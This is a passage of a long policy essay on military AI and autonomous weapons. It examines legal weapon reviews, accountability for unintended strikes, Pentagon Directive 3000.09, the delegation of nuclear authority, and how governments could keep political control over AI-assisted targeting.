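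A reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse otherwise. The reviewer could write limits on speed, terrain and weather into the rules of engagement, which is a practical way to turn a legal judgment into instructions operators will see. However, the review covers only what the law permits, and Article 36 doesn't require anyone to ask when the government would want the vehicle used.

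Whether targeting software needs a review depends mainly on what "means of warfare" covers, and the Protocol doesn't define the term. Buchan includes equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, even if it isn't a weapon. On this reading, ordinary navigation software doesn't need a review, but Israel's Lavender and Gospel do, even though people make the final targeting decisions. The argument is persuasive because a list of people to bomb clearly affects whom a force attacks.

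States can read the term more narrowly, though, and the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. It would review a program that recommends targets only if its lawyers treated the program as an integral part of a weapon. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, criticise a similar gap in definitions of autonomous weapons, which can exclude software that shapes lethal decisions without carrying them out. A drone that can destroy one lorry may therefore get a fuller legal check than software that proposes thousands of targets. Material changes also call for a new review, which is difficult to manage for software that changes often.

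### Who answers for an unintended strike

Suppose the commander's drone misidentifies a family's lorry as a military one and kills the family. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and a commander who honestly expected the drone to hit army vehicles did not intend to attack civilians. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes the resulting "accountability gap" as the difficulty of holding people criminally responsible when they have little or no control over a weapon's targeting. The article replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who objects by comparing machine mistakes with human ones. The comparison has some force, because a pilot who honestly misidentifies the lorry is also hard to convict.

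Under the criminal doctrine of command responsibility, a military superior is liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, so a superior isn't liable under this doctrine for its mistakes. The doctrine still applies to human crimes that involve machines, such as when a general does nothing about crews who deliberately send drones into markets.

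A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. It is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. Attribution is usually easy because the armed forces are part of the state, which is responsible for what they do even when they exceed their orders. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) traces the state's responsibility through the commander who authorises the weapon, and suggests treating a future system that can rewrite its own rules much like an organ of the state. *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* adds that individual and state responsibility operate side by side, so a failed prosecution doesn't release the state from responsibility.

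Governments might plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond their control that makes it impossible to comply with the law. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, argues that this defence should not shield them from responsibility for autonomous weapons. It is unavailable to a state that helped cause the event or accepted the risk of it, and a government that fields an unpredictable weapon has arguably done both.

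A reasonable mistake is a better defence. Many lawyers think a state doesn't breach the targeting rules if its forces acted in good faith and reasonably on the information they had. On that view, the family's relatives might have no legal claim against a state that tested its drone thoroughly. Some scholars would make states liable for serious violations even when they were careful, but states haven't accepted this.

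### An attack that no government chose

Separate rules govern whether a state may use force at all. The UN Charter bans force against other states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. A state may also use force on another state's territory with that state's consent. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the threat, which is a different test from the one that protects the mechanics.

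These rules are hard to apply when a machine fires first. A government might leave a coastal missile battery in automatic mode during a crisis, and the software could mistake a neighbour's patrol ship on a routine passage for an attacker and sink it. Nobody in the cabinet or at the battery would have chosen to fire on that ship.

The sinking is attributable to the state because its forces switched the battery on, but it is less clear that the state broke the Charter. On a strict reading it did, because no armed attack had occurred, so the right of self-defence never arose. But after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact, and several other governments seemed to agree. If they were right, the case depends on whether it was reasonable to leave that battery, with its record in tests, in automatic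 mode.

The neighbour must decide whether it has suffered an armed attack that entitles it to respond with force. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim of self-defence, noting among other things the lack of proof that the mine that struck one tanker was laid specifically to harm American ships. A mine is a crude autonomous weapon, so the same reasoning might exclude an accidental sinking, but the court didn't clearly make intention a general requirement. Even if the sinking counts as an armed attack, a forcible reply would be hard to justify as necessary once the first government had explained the fault and switched off the battery. That assumes the neighbour believes the explanation, which a government that had sunk the ship on purpose might also give.

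Just war theory requires, among other things, that a legitimate authority start the war. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) asks whether hostilities that a machine starts without human oversight can meet the theory's moral standards. The UN Charter has no equivalent rule about who within a state must decide. It binds the state as a whole, so an attack is an act of the state whether a president orders it or a lieutenant launches it against orders.

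Humanitarian law comes slightly closer to requiring political control, because it places some duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC insists that those must be people. Either a captain or a cabinet would meet that requirement, so national law has to settle which level decides, for instance through a legislature's war powers.

The treaty the ICRC wants would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and would restrict the targets, area and duration of the rest. It would not specify a level of government either. It might still help political leaders, because they can set a time limit far more easily than they can assess a neural network. In November, though, the CCW's review conference failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate such a treaty, according to the ICRC (2026).

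### Is the law at fault?

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that AI creates no accountability gap of its own. The argument has four premises:

1. Weapons have never had intentions. The intention behind a rifle shot or a missile strike belongs to whoever authorises it, and the same is true of an algorithm.
2. Commanders must be able to foresee a weapon's effects reasonably well. If they can't, using it is already wrong.
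3. People can exercise control in advance, by testing a system, restricting its use and refusing to authorise it. They don't need to be able to stop it at the last second.
4. Responsibility follows authority. A ship's captain answers for a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep, because she should have built a crew that could manage without her.

Filler concludes that when nobody is held responsible for a machine's mistake, the cause is an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. The technology may make it easier to assign responsibility, because a system that records the factors behind its decisions leaves better evidence than a tired officer's memory.

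The best reply to this argument is that the captain can lose her command without any criminal intent, while a war crimes court needs proof of what the accused knew and intended. Filler uses "command responsibility" to mean a commander's professional duty, not the criminal doctrine, so the argument shows that someone ought to answer for a failure but not that a court could convict them. Even a careful institution can also have a failure that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. And when dozens of people design, train, test and approve a system, each may contribute too little to be blamed for what it does. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem".

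Filler would deal with that by dividing responsibility. Developers would answer for foreseeable flaws, operators for their judgment in context, commanders for authorising use, and states for the legal framework. The scheme is sensible, but senior leaders have little incentive to adopt it because, as Filler recognises, they can claim to have known too little, which pushes the blame down to their subordinates.

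Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts more of the blame on the law. Humanitarian law treats each attack as the result of a distinct human decision, and international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Many AI weapons don't fit these assumptions, because a learning system may do things its designers never foresaw and a swarm's behavior comes from many machines interacting. If a drone has no link to its operator, it may be impossible to verify what its sensors detected, even afterwards. If a drone kills unforeseeably in those conditions, its commander is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that field such weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

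*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36 (named after the treaty provision), calls for rules to stop AI-driven systems from becoming the primary basis for life-and-death decisions.

The strongest objection to Castellanos-Jankiewicz is that much of existing law doesn't depend on individual intent. A state can be responsible even if no commander is guilty, and the duty of precaution applies before launch. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user can't predict to firing blind, which makes the launch itself unlawful. In the Zaporizhzhia case, a court could ask whether the petrol station was a military objective and whether deaths nearby were foreseeable, without knowing why the drone exploded where it did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz could answer that few courts can try a state without its consent, but a new treaty would face the same problem.

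Filler is more convincing about who should be held responsible, while Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more convincing about how rarely a criminal court will convict anyone. Both focus on the people who build, launch and command these weapons. It is harder to hold a minister legally responsible for demanding more targets than officers can properly check. Lawyers can examine every strike and every officer's precautions, but the demand itself may break no rule unless the minister ordered or knowingly tolerated crimes.

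## What would an adaptive legal doctrine have to do?

International law leaves each government to decide who approves an attack, which changes to a system need a new review and how much checking its officers must do. A government can revise those choices as the software changes. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, want states to build a common, "adaptive" legal and governance framework that evolves with AI. Adaptability alone guarantees little, since a government can loosen its rules as easily as tighten them.

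An adaptive doctrine would have to meet at least seven requirements if the aim is political control. Nobody appears to have proposed all seven together. Some of the requirements extend existing proposals, while others are inferences from failures in recent wars.

| Requirement | Failure or gap it answers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decisions that stay with political leaders | The law of war does not specify which level of government decides, and software can filter out options before leaders see them | Proposed for nuclear launch; the wider list is an inference |
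| 2. Turn political limits into terms that operators and systems can follow | A commander could lawfully strike a power station that the president has put off limits | Inference |
| 3. Fix in advance what reopens an approval | A supplier can replace the model inside an approved system | Proposed |
| 4. Produce records that outsiders can judge | Outsiders cannot establish how officers used the software in Gaza or before the Minab strike | Audits proposed; outside access is an inference |
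| 5. Let leaders tighten limits during a war | A drone without a communications link cannot receive a new order | Proposed for commanders; extending it to governments is an inference |
| 6. Keep core humanitarian rules beyond adaptation | Officials could present weaker protection of civilians as an update | Existing treaties and custom |
| 7. Demand stated reasons for any loosening | Practice can relax before anyone decides that it should | Inference |

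### Reserving decisions and translating limits

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to ban AI systems from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University, recommends that the Pentagon design command structures for "adaptive" authority, which can shift between people and machines. The government would then need a list of decisions over which authority never shifts. Without one, authority over the government's own decisions could shift too.

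Beyond nuclear launch, the list might include authorizing a new category of target, extending attacks to another country and setting the number of civilian deaths that an officer may risk without asking a superior. It should probably also include the seemingly technical choice of goals by which software ranks possible strikes, because a ranking by military value can keep the leader from seeing the mildest option.

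The main drawback of reserving decisions for leaders is that it takes up their attention. A president who has an hour a day for reserved decisions and needs ten minutes for each can make six. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day, so the list can cover categories and thresholds but very few individual strikes, and leaders have to delegate the rest. Reserved decisions also slow operations, although some delay is useful.

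A political limit such as Trump's pause on energy strikes needs more detail before a targeting system can apply it. Staff might have listed power plants, refineries and substations, and set the software to treat any unlisted electrical installation as covered. An officer looking at a power station would then have seen the president's order next to the confidence score. When the pause was due to end, at 8 p.m. on 6 April, the system could have prompted someone to ask the White House for instructions instead of releasing the targets automatically.

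The closest published argument is a complaint in The Cove that Australia has yet to choose a standard for an officer who has ninety seconds to approve a model's recommendation. That argument concerns the operator rather than the political limit.

Any such translation will get some cases wrong. The list might protect a disused plant where the enemy stores missiles and omit a pumping station that matters to the negotiations. An enemy who learns the list can park launchers beside protected sites. Commanders therefore need a quick way to request an exception, and someone with the authority to grant it must be available at all hours.

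### Reopening approvals and tightening limits

With older weapons, one approval could last for years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains that systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then instructions, so engineers can in principle specify their behaviour completely. A machine-learning model's behaviour, however, can change when it is retrained or used in a new environment. For example, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that a system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe may perform worse in the tropics. They also note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not define what makes an update "substantial" enough to require new validation.

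An adaptive doctrine could specify its triggers: a new model version, a new type of target, unfamiliar terrain, a measured rise in errors or a change in political instructions. Political instructions are included because a system can work without error and still carry out a policy that political leaders have since changed.

The difficulty is that military AI can change faster than lawyers can review it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* argues that forces should update AI targeting in the field quickly, sometimes within hours, and examines when such a change requires a new legal review. Suppose a developer releases a version every three days and a review takes 14 days. By the end of the review, there will be four newer versions. If every change requires a review, soldiers will have to keep using old software, including faults that the update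 would have fixed.

If only large changes trigger a review, small ones can add up without one. Suppose ten updates each raise the rate of false identifications by half a percentage point, and a review requires a rise of one point. If each version is compared only with the one before it, the rate can rise by five points without a review. Comparing each version with the last one that lawyers approved would trigger a review at the second update. Faster testing could ease the problem, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold.

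Governments also need to be able to tighten the limits on an operation already under way. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* argues that human command must remain able to intervene in, redirect or terminate action at every level. If units have a working link, governments can send them a new political limit through the database that supplies their targets.

Permission to attack could expire for units that may lose contact with headquarters. If a unit's permission lapses after six hours unless headquarters renews it, the unit can keep launching drones under the old limit for at most six hours. Drones already in the air could continue until their fuel or batteries run out. But an enemy who jams communications for six hours also stops the attacks. In a war with heavy jamming, a government would probably have to choose a longer period and accept slower control.

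### Records, fixed rules and reasons

Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, argue that systems that can give clear reasons for their actions should be authorised for combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead put real-world performance ahead of interpretability, because researchers lack good standards for interpreting complex models. Performance seems the better test for approving a system, since a model can produce a fluent explanation that does not match how it reached its answer.

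Investigators looking into a strike like the one on the school in Minab would need to know the date of the image, the software version, any warnings on the screen, how long each person spent on the file and which options the software ranked lower. They could read all of this without interpreting a neural network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose failure audits and monitoring after deployment, which would produce some of this information. The military could then share it with outsiders, such as cleared legislators, an inspector general or a court, without publishing it. But the records would be valuable to an enemy and could incriminate the officers who kept them, so a force has a reason to record as little as possible.

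No national doctrine can cancel the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Treating these rules as fixed would stop a government from presenting a breach of them as a routine revision. Nearly everyone accepts this in principle, including lawyers who want looser limits. Following the rules can mean giving up a military advantage, but states accepted that when they accepted the rules. The problem is that officials can reinterpret words like "feasible" without changing the rules themselves.

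A duty to give reasons would apply to such reinterpretations and to policies stricter than the law. An official who relaxed a limit would have to state what was changing, why, for which operations and until when. Officials could tighten a limit without such a statement, so that caution is always quicker. The duty would make it harder for commanders to drift into treating autonomous attacks as a necessity and stop waiting for permission, a risk Small Wars Journal raises about Ukraine. Giving reasons would also take time and expose leaders to criticism, and governments might avoid adopting generous protections in the first place, knowing they would have to defend dropping them.

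### Precise rules or broad standards

A rule settles a question in advance, for example by banning strikes on power plants before 8 p.m. on 6 April. A standard states an aim and leaves people to work out what it requires in each case. The US requirement that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force is a very open standard.

The phrase gives no way to determine whether 72 seconds per target is enough time for an officer. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that it is, because the software passed its tests and the targets were urgent. A critic could disagree, and neither could cite a number in support. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the phrase comes without metrics for sufficient judgment. They add that, according to critics, it can hide responsibility behind vague assurances about a system's design, especially when a contractor gives them.

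If a rule required ten minutes of human review before every strike, an inspector could check compliance from the log. But a ship's crew with a missile 40 seconds away would have to break the rule to survive, and an officer on land could satisfy it by waiting ten minutes without reviewing anything. Wording that leaves the review time open is useful in cases like the ship's, where a system has to respond faster than people can.

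The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule makes more sense when the same kind of decision recurs often. If a rule takes *w* more hours to write than a standard and saves *s* hours each time someone applies it, it pays for itself once the number of decisions, *n*, is large enough that

*n* × *s* > *w*.

Suppose a detailed rule for reviewing targets takes 300 more hours to write than a standard but saves six minutes per strike. It would make up the extra drafting time after 3,000 strikes, and Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes in Iran. This calculation leaves out mistakes, which may matter more than staff time because a bad rule can cause the same mistake thousands of times, while the mistakes people make in applying a standard vary.

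DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) for "meaningful human control" of AI at the Defense Department, a phrase humanitarian campaigners also use. It sounds stricter than "appropriate" judgment, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues find that it too lacks measurable criteria, particularly when events move fast or many machines act together.

An adaptive doctrine should probably keep a broad standard and attach rules for particular systems and missions. For missile defence, a rule could require a trained supervisor who can switch the system off. For planned attacks on buildings, another could require a check of the image date, a search for nearby schools and clinics, and a cap on how many targets one officer reviews per shift. The government could revise these rules as software improves and rely on the standard for unforeseen cases. The cap would be especially useful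 for political control, because a minister who wanted more targets would also have to provide more reviewers.

### When adaptation becomes permission

Most of the people who know enough to revise targeting rules work for the armed forces, which will often want more freedom of action. An adaptive doctrine could therefore become a respectable way to remove limits. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) provides the best evidence for this worry, though it is not mainly about AI. It describes how a group of US military lawyers is trying to reshape the American understanding of the law of armed conflict.

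Modirzadeh, a Harvard law professor, began the research in 2023, when military lawyers she had long known started talking about "large-scale combat operations", meaning war against an opponent of similar strength, above all China. She read legal scholarship, doctrine and military journals, and talked at length with current and former US military legal advisers and their counterparts in allied forces. She describes the lawyers' project without taking a position on whether their reading of the law is correct.

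The project's most influential text is *The Eighteenth Gap* (2021), by Charles Pede, then the US Army's most senior lawyer, and Colonel Peter Hayden. An Army study had listed 17 gaps in the force's ability to fight a conventional war after years of counterterrorism. The eighteenth, according to Pede and Hayden, was that soldiers and the public had come to mistake two decades of cautious policy for law. The lawyers call this the counterterrorism "hangover".

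Modirzadeh finds that they leave the wording of the core rules alone but remove what American practice had added to them. On distinction, they would relax demands for near-certain identification and let junior commanders decide with limited information. On proportionality, they stress that the law sets no fixed ratio between civilian harm and military gain, and they include national survival when calculating that gain. On precautions, they expect warnings to civilians, central legal review and teams that challenge the evidence to be unfeasible in a fast war. Civilians could then expect only the minimum protection the law requires.

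The most important change for political control is in who decides. In counterterrorism campaigns, an officer often needed a superior's approval for a strike if the expected civilian casualties exceeded a set number. Two Army lawyers who ran exercises in Europe wrote in 2018 that they had asked for a high cut-off, and for the lowest possible level of command to have the power to exceed it. If the cut-off rises from 5 to 50 (invented figures), a strike with 30 expected casualties no longer needs a superior's approval. The strike may be lawful either way, but senior officers and the government lose the chance to stop it and the information that a request for approval provides.

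In 2025, Lieutenant General Milford Beagle and two senior military lawyers published a scenario about a fictional Major Casey, who must decide whether to strike what look like apartment buildings but probably hide important enemy weapons. He thinks the strike could cause tens of civilian casualties, or as many as a hundred. He cannot reach his lawyer, and his link to division headquarters has been down for four hours. He concludes that the strike is lawful but hesitates because he remembers the criticism of earlier strikes in Afghanistan. Beagle and his co-authors want to eliminate this hesitation, but Modirzadeh suggests that others may see it as the last chance for moral and legal reflection.

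She also finds growing resistance to outside scrutiny. Military lawyers have long argued, with good support in the law, that investigators should judge an attack by what the commander knew and not by its results. Some now come close to arguing that only people involved in an attack can judge it. She contrasts this with what followed the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. After a *New York Times* investigation cast doubt on the official account, the Pentagon held an inquiry and admitted that the target was an aid worker with no known ties to armed groups. Modirzadeh expects fewer such inquiries if these lawyers prevail, but she acknowledges that this part of the article is partly speculative.

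The lawyers have a serious case. They say they are separating the law from policies that suited weaker enemies, not loosening it. In counterterrorism campaigns, American forces controlled the skies and could often choose when to strike. Against China they might have neither air superiority nor reliable communications, and some military medical planning assumes 3,000 or more casualties a day. A commander who waits for permission might miss an enemy formation and then lose soldiers to it. Pede also argues that a company commander in a running battle cannot stop to preserve evidence. Software that keeps its own log would remove some, but not all, of that burden.

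Others outside the military legal corps agree. The retired Air Force general David Deptula made a similar case in *Remarks for National Security Law Conference* (2023), after praising military lawyers as indispensable. The law professor Geoffrey Corn expects the scale, speed and intensity of large manoeuvre operations to create legal problems substantially different from those of counter-insurgency. *Battle for Legitimacy in Urban Warfare*, from the Washington advocacy group JINSA, notes that the Obama administration required near certainty of no civilian casualties for strikes outside active war zones, but never for strikes in Afghanistan. This supports the lawyers' point that the strictest limits were policies for particular operations.

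An article in War on the Rocks replies that going back to the legal basics overlooks how much more danger civilians face when large battles take place in crowded areas. Both sides can be right, since a bigger war makes precautions harder to take and also more necessary. AI weakens the lawyers' assumption that commanders will lack time and information, because software may supply some of both. If a program can check a building against a current list of schools in two seconds, that check is feasible even in a fast war, and the duty of precaution would require it.

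Modirzadeh gives strong evidence of what these lawyers want but weaker evidence of their influence. Her central texts are by senior officers writing under their own names. But she does not say how many interviews she conducted, some senior officials told her that the lawyers were outliers, and she does not show that their ideas altered any particular strike. She also attributes a warning about the restrictions of the last war to one of the lawyers, when it came from Deptula, who spoke as a "warfighter". Discussion with outsiders has also continued. The Lieber Institute is based at West Point and published many of the texts she cites. Its *Counterterrorism Thinking and "Large-Scale Combat Operations"* reports that the institute held an expert workshop on the subject with her Harvard programme and the ICRC.

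Keeping the core rules fixed would have made almost no difference here, because the lawyers accept those rules. They disagree with humanitarian groups about what counts as "feasible" or "excessive". A government could also freeze its official interpretation of those words, but it could not then demand more when software made new checks possible. To avoid this, it could let officials tighten an interpretation at any time and require reasons only when they relax it.

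A duty to give reasons would probably have helped more. The lawyers did explain theirs, and Pede urged colleagues to "flood the zone" with articles on the subject, but those articles argued for a change of culture. An official statement would have to justify a particular order. For example, officials might state that the casualty cut-off will rise from 5 to 50 for one year, only in a war with China, because commanders may lose contact with headquarters. Officers could not then use the higher figure in a war like the one against Iran, where the president could approve a strike plan every afternoon. But the duty would not protect Major Casey's hesitation, because the Army could train it out of him without changing any rule.

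In 2025, according to Modirzadeh, Pentagon leaders decided to gut the department's centre for reducing civilian harm, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force without explanation. Leaders who can do that can also rewrite an internal doctrine that requires reasons. The duty to give reasons would have to come from outside the department, most plausibly from a legislature, and somebody there would need the power to reject a bad reason.

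### A fixed prohibition, or present law alone

A fixed prohibition would be harder to loosen. It is also easy to state and gives outsiders a clear test, provided that states can define what they are banning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point to an influential definition of autonomous weapons that covers only systems able to expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. This excludes most systems now in use. Critics of the American definition object that it is too broad, since it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. A ban on autonomous weapons would also leave out software that only recommends targets, so it would not address target lists too long for anyone to check. Nor could a treaty contain a limit as temporary as Trump's five-day pause on energy strikes.

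Relying on present law alone does not keep the legal limits fixed, although it avoids years of negotiation and the core rules already bind states that would never sign a new treaty. Some defence officials consider these rules and policies such as Directive 3000.09 sufficient. But the lawyers in Modirzadeh's study are trying to change the working meaning of the law without amending a treaty, and they have no duty to record which protections would disappear. Officials will reinterpret the law whether or not a government adopts an adaptive doctrine, but the doctrine would at least make them do it at known points, on the record and with reasons.

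A government can combine these approaches. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want outright bans on AI that makes nuclear launch decisions or directs human soldiers. For other systems, they propose a standing international forum that keeps revising the testing standards. A ban makes sense for nuclear launch because a mistake would be catastrophic however good the software was. It makes less sense for a targeting program, because one version may be unreliable and the next safer than a tired analyst.

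## Which decisions can political leaders keep, and how can they delegate the rest?

Political leaders have time to decide only a few military questions a day, so they keep some decisions for themselves and set in advance the terms on which officers and machines make the rest. Armies have long delegated this way to people, but a machine needs fuller instructions because it can't infer what its superiors left out.

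### Ways to divide authority

A government can reserve some decisions for its head, however urgent they seem. It can also assign decisions to different ranks according to what is at stake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, The New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved all of them. The rule looks like a weak restraint, although planners may have redesigned other strikes to stay under the threshold, and Rumsfeld at least learned how many civilian deaths to expect from the strikes he approved. If software produces the casualty estimates, the people who configure it also influence which strikes reach the minister.

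Rules of engagement cover much of what lies below those levels. Among other things, they specify whether a unit needs permission to fire or may fire unless a superior objects. The difference matters most when the radio fails, because a unit that needs permission must then hold its fire, while one that doesn't may still shoot.

Finally, a government can delegate authority within limits of area, time, target class and amount of force. For example, it might let a unit send 20 autonomous drones over one valley between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. to attack armoured vehicles, with one warhead each. A minister can understand all of those limits without understanding the software, and can use them to control risk. If 2% of the drones' attacks hit something they shouldn't, and each of *n* drones attacks once, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

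1 − 0.98ⁿ.

That is about 33% for 20 drones and 10% for five. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't. Software that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably mistake the next one too, so the choice of valley may matter more than the number of drones.

Officers put much less in writing when they delegate to each other. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes the American strategist John Boyd, who compared mission command to a contract between superior and subordinate and thought the secret of the German version lay in what people left unstated. A drone has only its programming, so it can't fill in the unstated part as a lieutenant who has served under a colonel for two years can.

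In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) recommends "adaptive" authority, under which people would directly control decisions that risk escalation and only supervise the machines when speed matters more. But a decision can require speed and risk escalation at the same time, as when a missile approaches past a neutral ship. Annett doesn't rank the two concerns, so a government that adopted the scheme would have to decide beforehand which takes priority.

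### Nuclear weapons

The use of nuclear weapons is the clearest example of a decision that political leaders keep. In the United States, it belongs to the president. Even so, Cold War presidents delegated some of this authority because a surprise attack might kill them or cut their communications. In 1956, Dwight Eisenhower authorized in advance the use of nuclear weapons in air defence. By the end of 1959, a few senior commanders also had written instructions allowing them to retaliate if the country was under nuclear attack and they couldn't reach the president in time.

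In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a commander facing a large Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if communications failed. Kennedy left this delegated authority in place, but in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe to stop units from arming them without a code from above. The locks physically enforced the limit on that authority, whereas the written instructions depended on officers reading them as the president intended.

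The instructions also went out of date. Until October 1968, according to declassified notes of a White House meeting, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or missing. The two countries had been open rivals for years, so the United States might have destroyed one for an attack by the other. Lyndon Johnson approved changes that allowed a response against the attacker alone and removed the nuclear response to a conventional attack.

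The Soviet Union went further towards automation with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in the 1980s. According to former Soviet officers, leaders could activate it in a crisis. If the system then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a small crew in a bunker, rather than a machine, could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile force.

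Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. The Lima statement probably required little concession from either side, since neither is known to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine. But it gave the two rivals a shared statement to cite against anyone who later proposed doing so.

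The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, while AI seems more likely to be used to prepare the warning data and the list of options that a president sees. A president who has six minutes, one alarming assessment and three options drafted by software would still count as the human in control. The statement also doesn't define control or provide any way to verify it. Biden left office two months later, and a political statement binds a successor only as far as the successor accepts it. Neither government appears to have renounced the statement since, but no treaty appears to have followed.

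### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, reserves no decisions for the president. It relies mainly on design standards and a review by senior officials. For both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, it requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean that someone approves each target. The directive doesn't use the phrase "in the loop", though commentators often describe it as keeping a human there. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

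A more specific clause comes close to a rule for delegation. Under it, weapons must complete their attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that can't must break off the attack or get further input from its operator.

Some weapons need approval from senior officials as well:

| Weapon and intended use | Senior approval |
|---|---|
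| Autonomous weapon outside the exemptions below | Before formal development and again before fielding |
| Approved autonomous weapon whose algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the approval | Both approvals again |
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no intended autonomous mode | Exempt |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against urgent or mass attacks, and fires only at materiel (equipment) | Exempt |
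| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends deployed drones or uncrewed vessels and fires only at materiel | Exempt |
| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt |
| Cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons | Directive does not apply |

Three officials must approve a weapon before development, and three must approve it before fielding. The first three are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The under secretaries are civilians whom the president appoints, so civilian officials can block a weapon at either stage. But they approve a type of weapon and its intended use, and a commander may use it years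 later in a war none of them had in mind.

If there is an "urgent military need", any of these four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't remove the human judgment standard, which is in a different part of the directive.

Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, and the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Other governments use similarly open wording. The Cove quotes NATO's "appropriate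 levels of judgment and care" and a call by 42 states for "meaningful human control", but neither phrase specifies which decisions a minister should keep.

The Pentagon took more than ten years to make the first major revision of its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original, discusses the changes. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for the next revision, which made it due by 3 September. The memorandum also orders yearly reviews, which according to Small Wars Journal (2026) are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons are used within the chain of command. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text was still the latest public one. Some legislators may know more, because US law requires the department to notify congressional committees of changes within 30 days.

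DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego about the dangers a "compressed" schedule poses to American troops and allies. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

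The dispute over definitions affects who has to approve what. Just Security argues for updating the existing definitions without an overhaul. CSIS's proposal to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system would go further and bring a program such as Maven under the human judgment standard. Senior officials still might not have to approve the program, though. If an operator still selected each target, it would probably count as semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval. A government that wanted ministers or their deputies to approve targeting software would have to change the exemption as well as the definition.

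### Advance control directives

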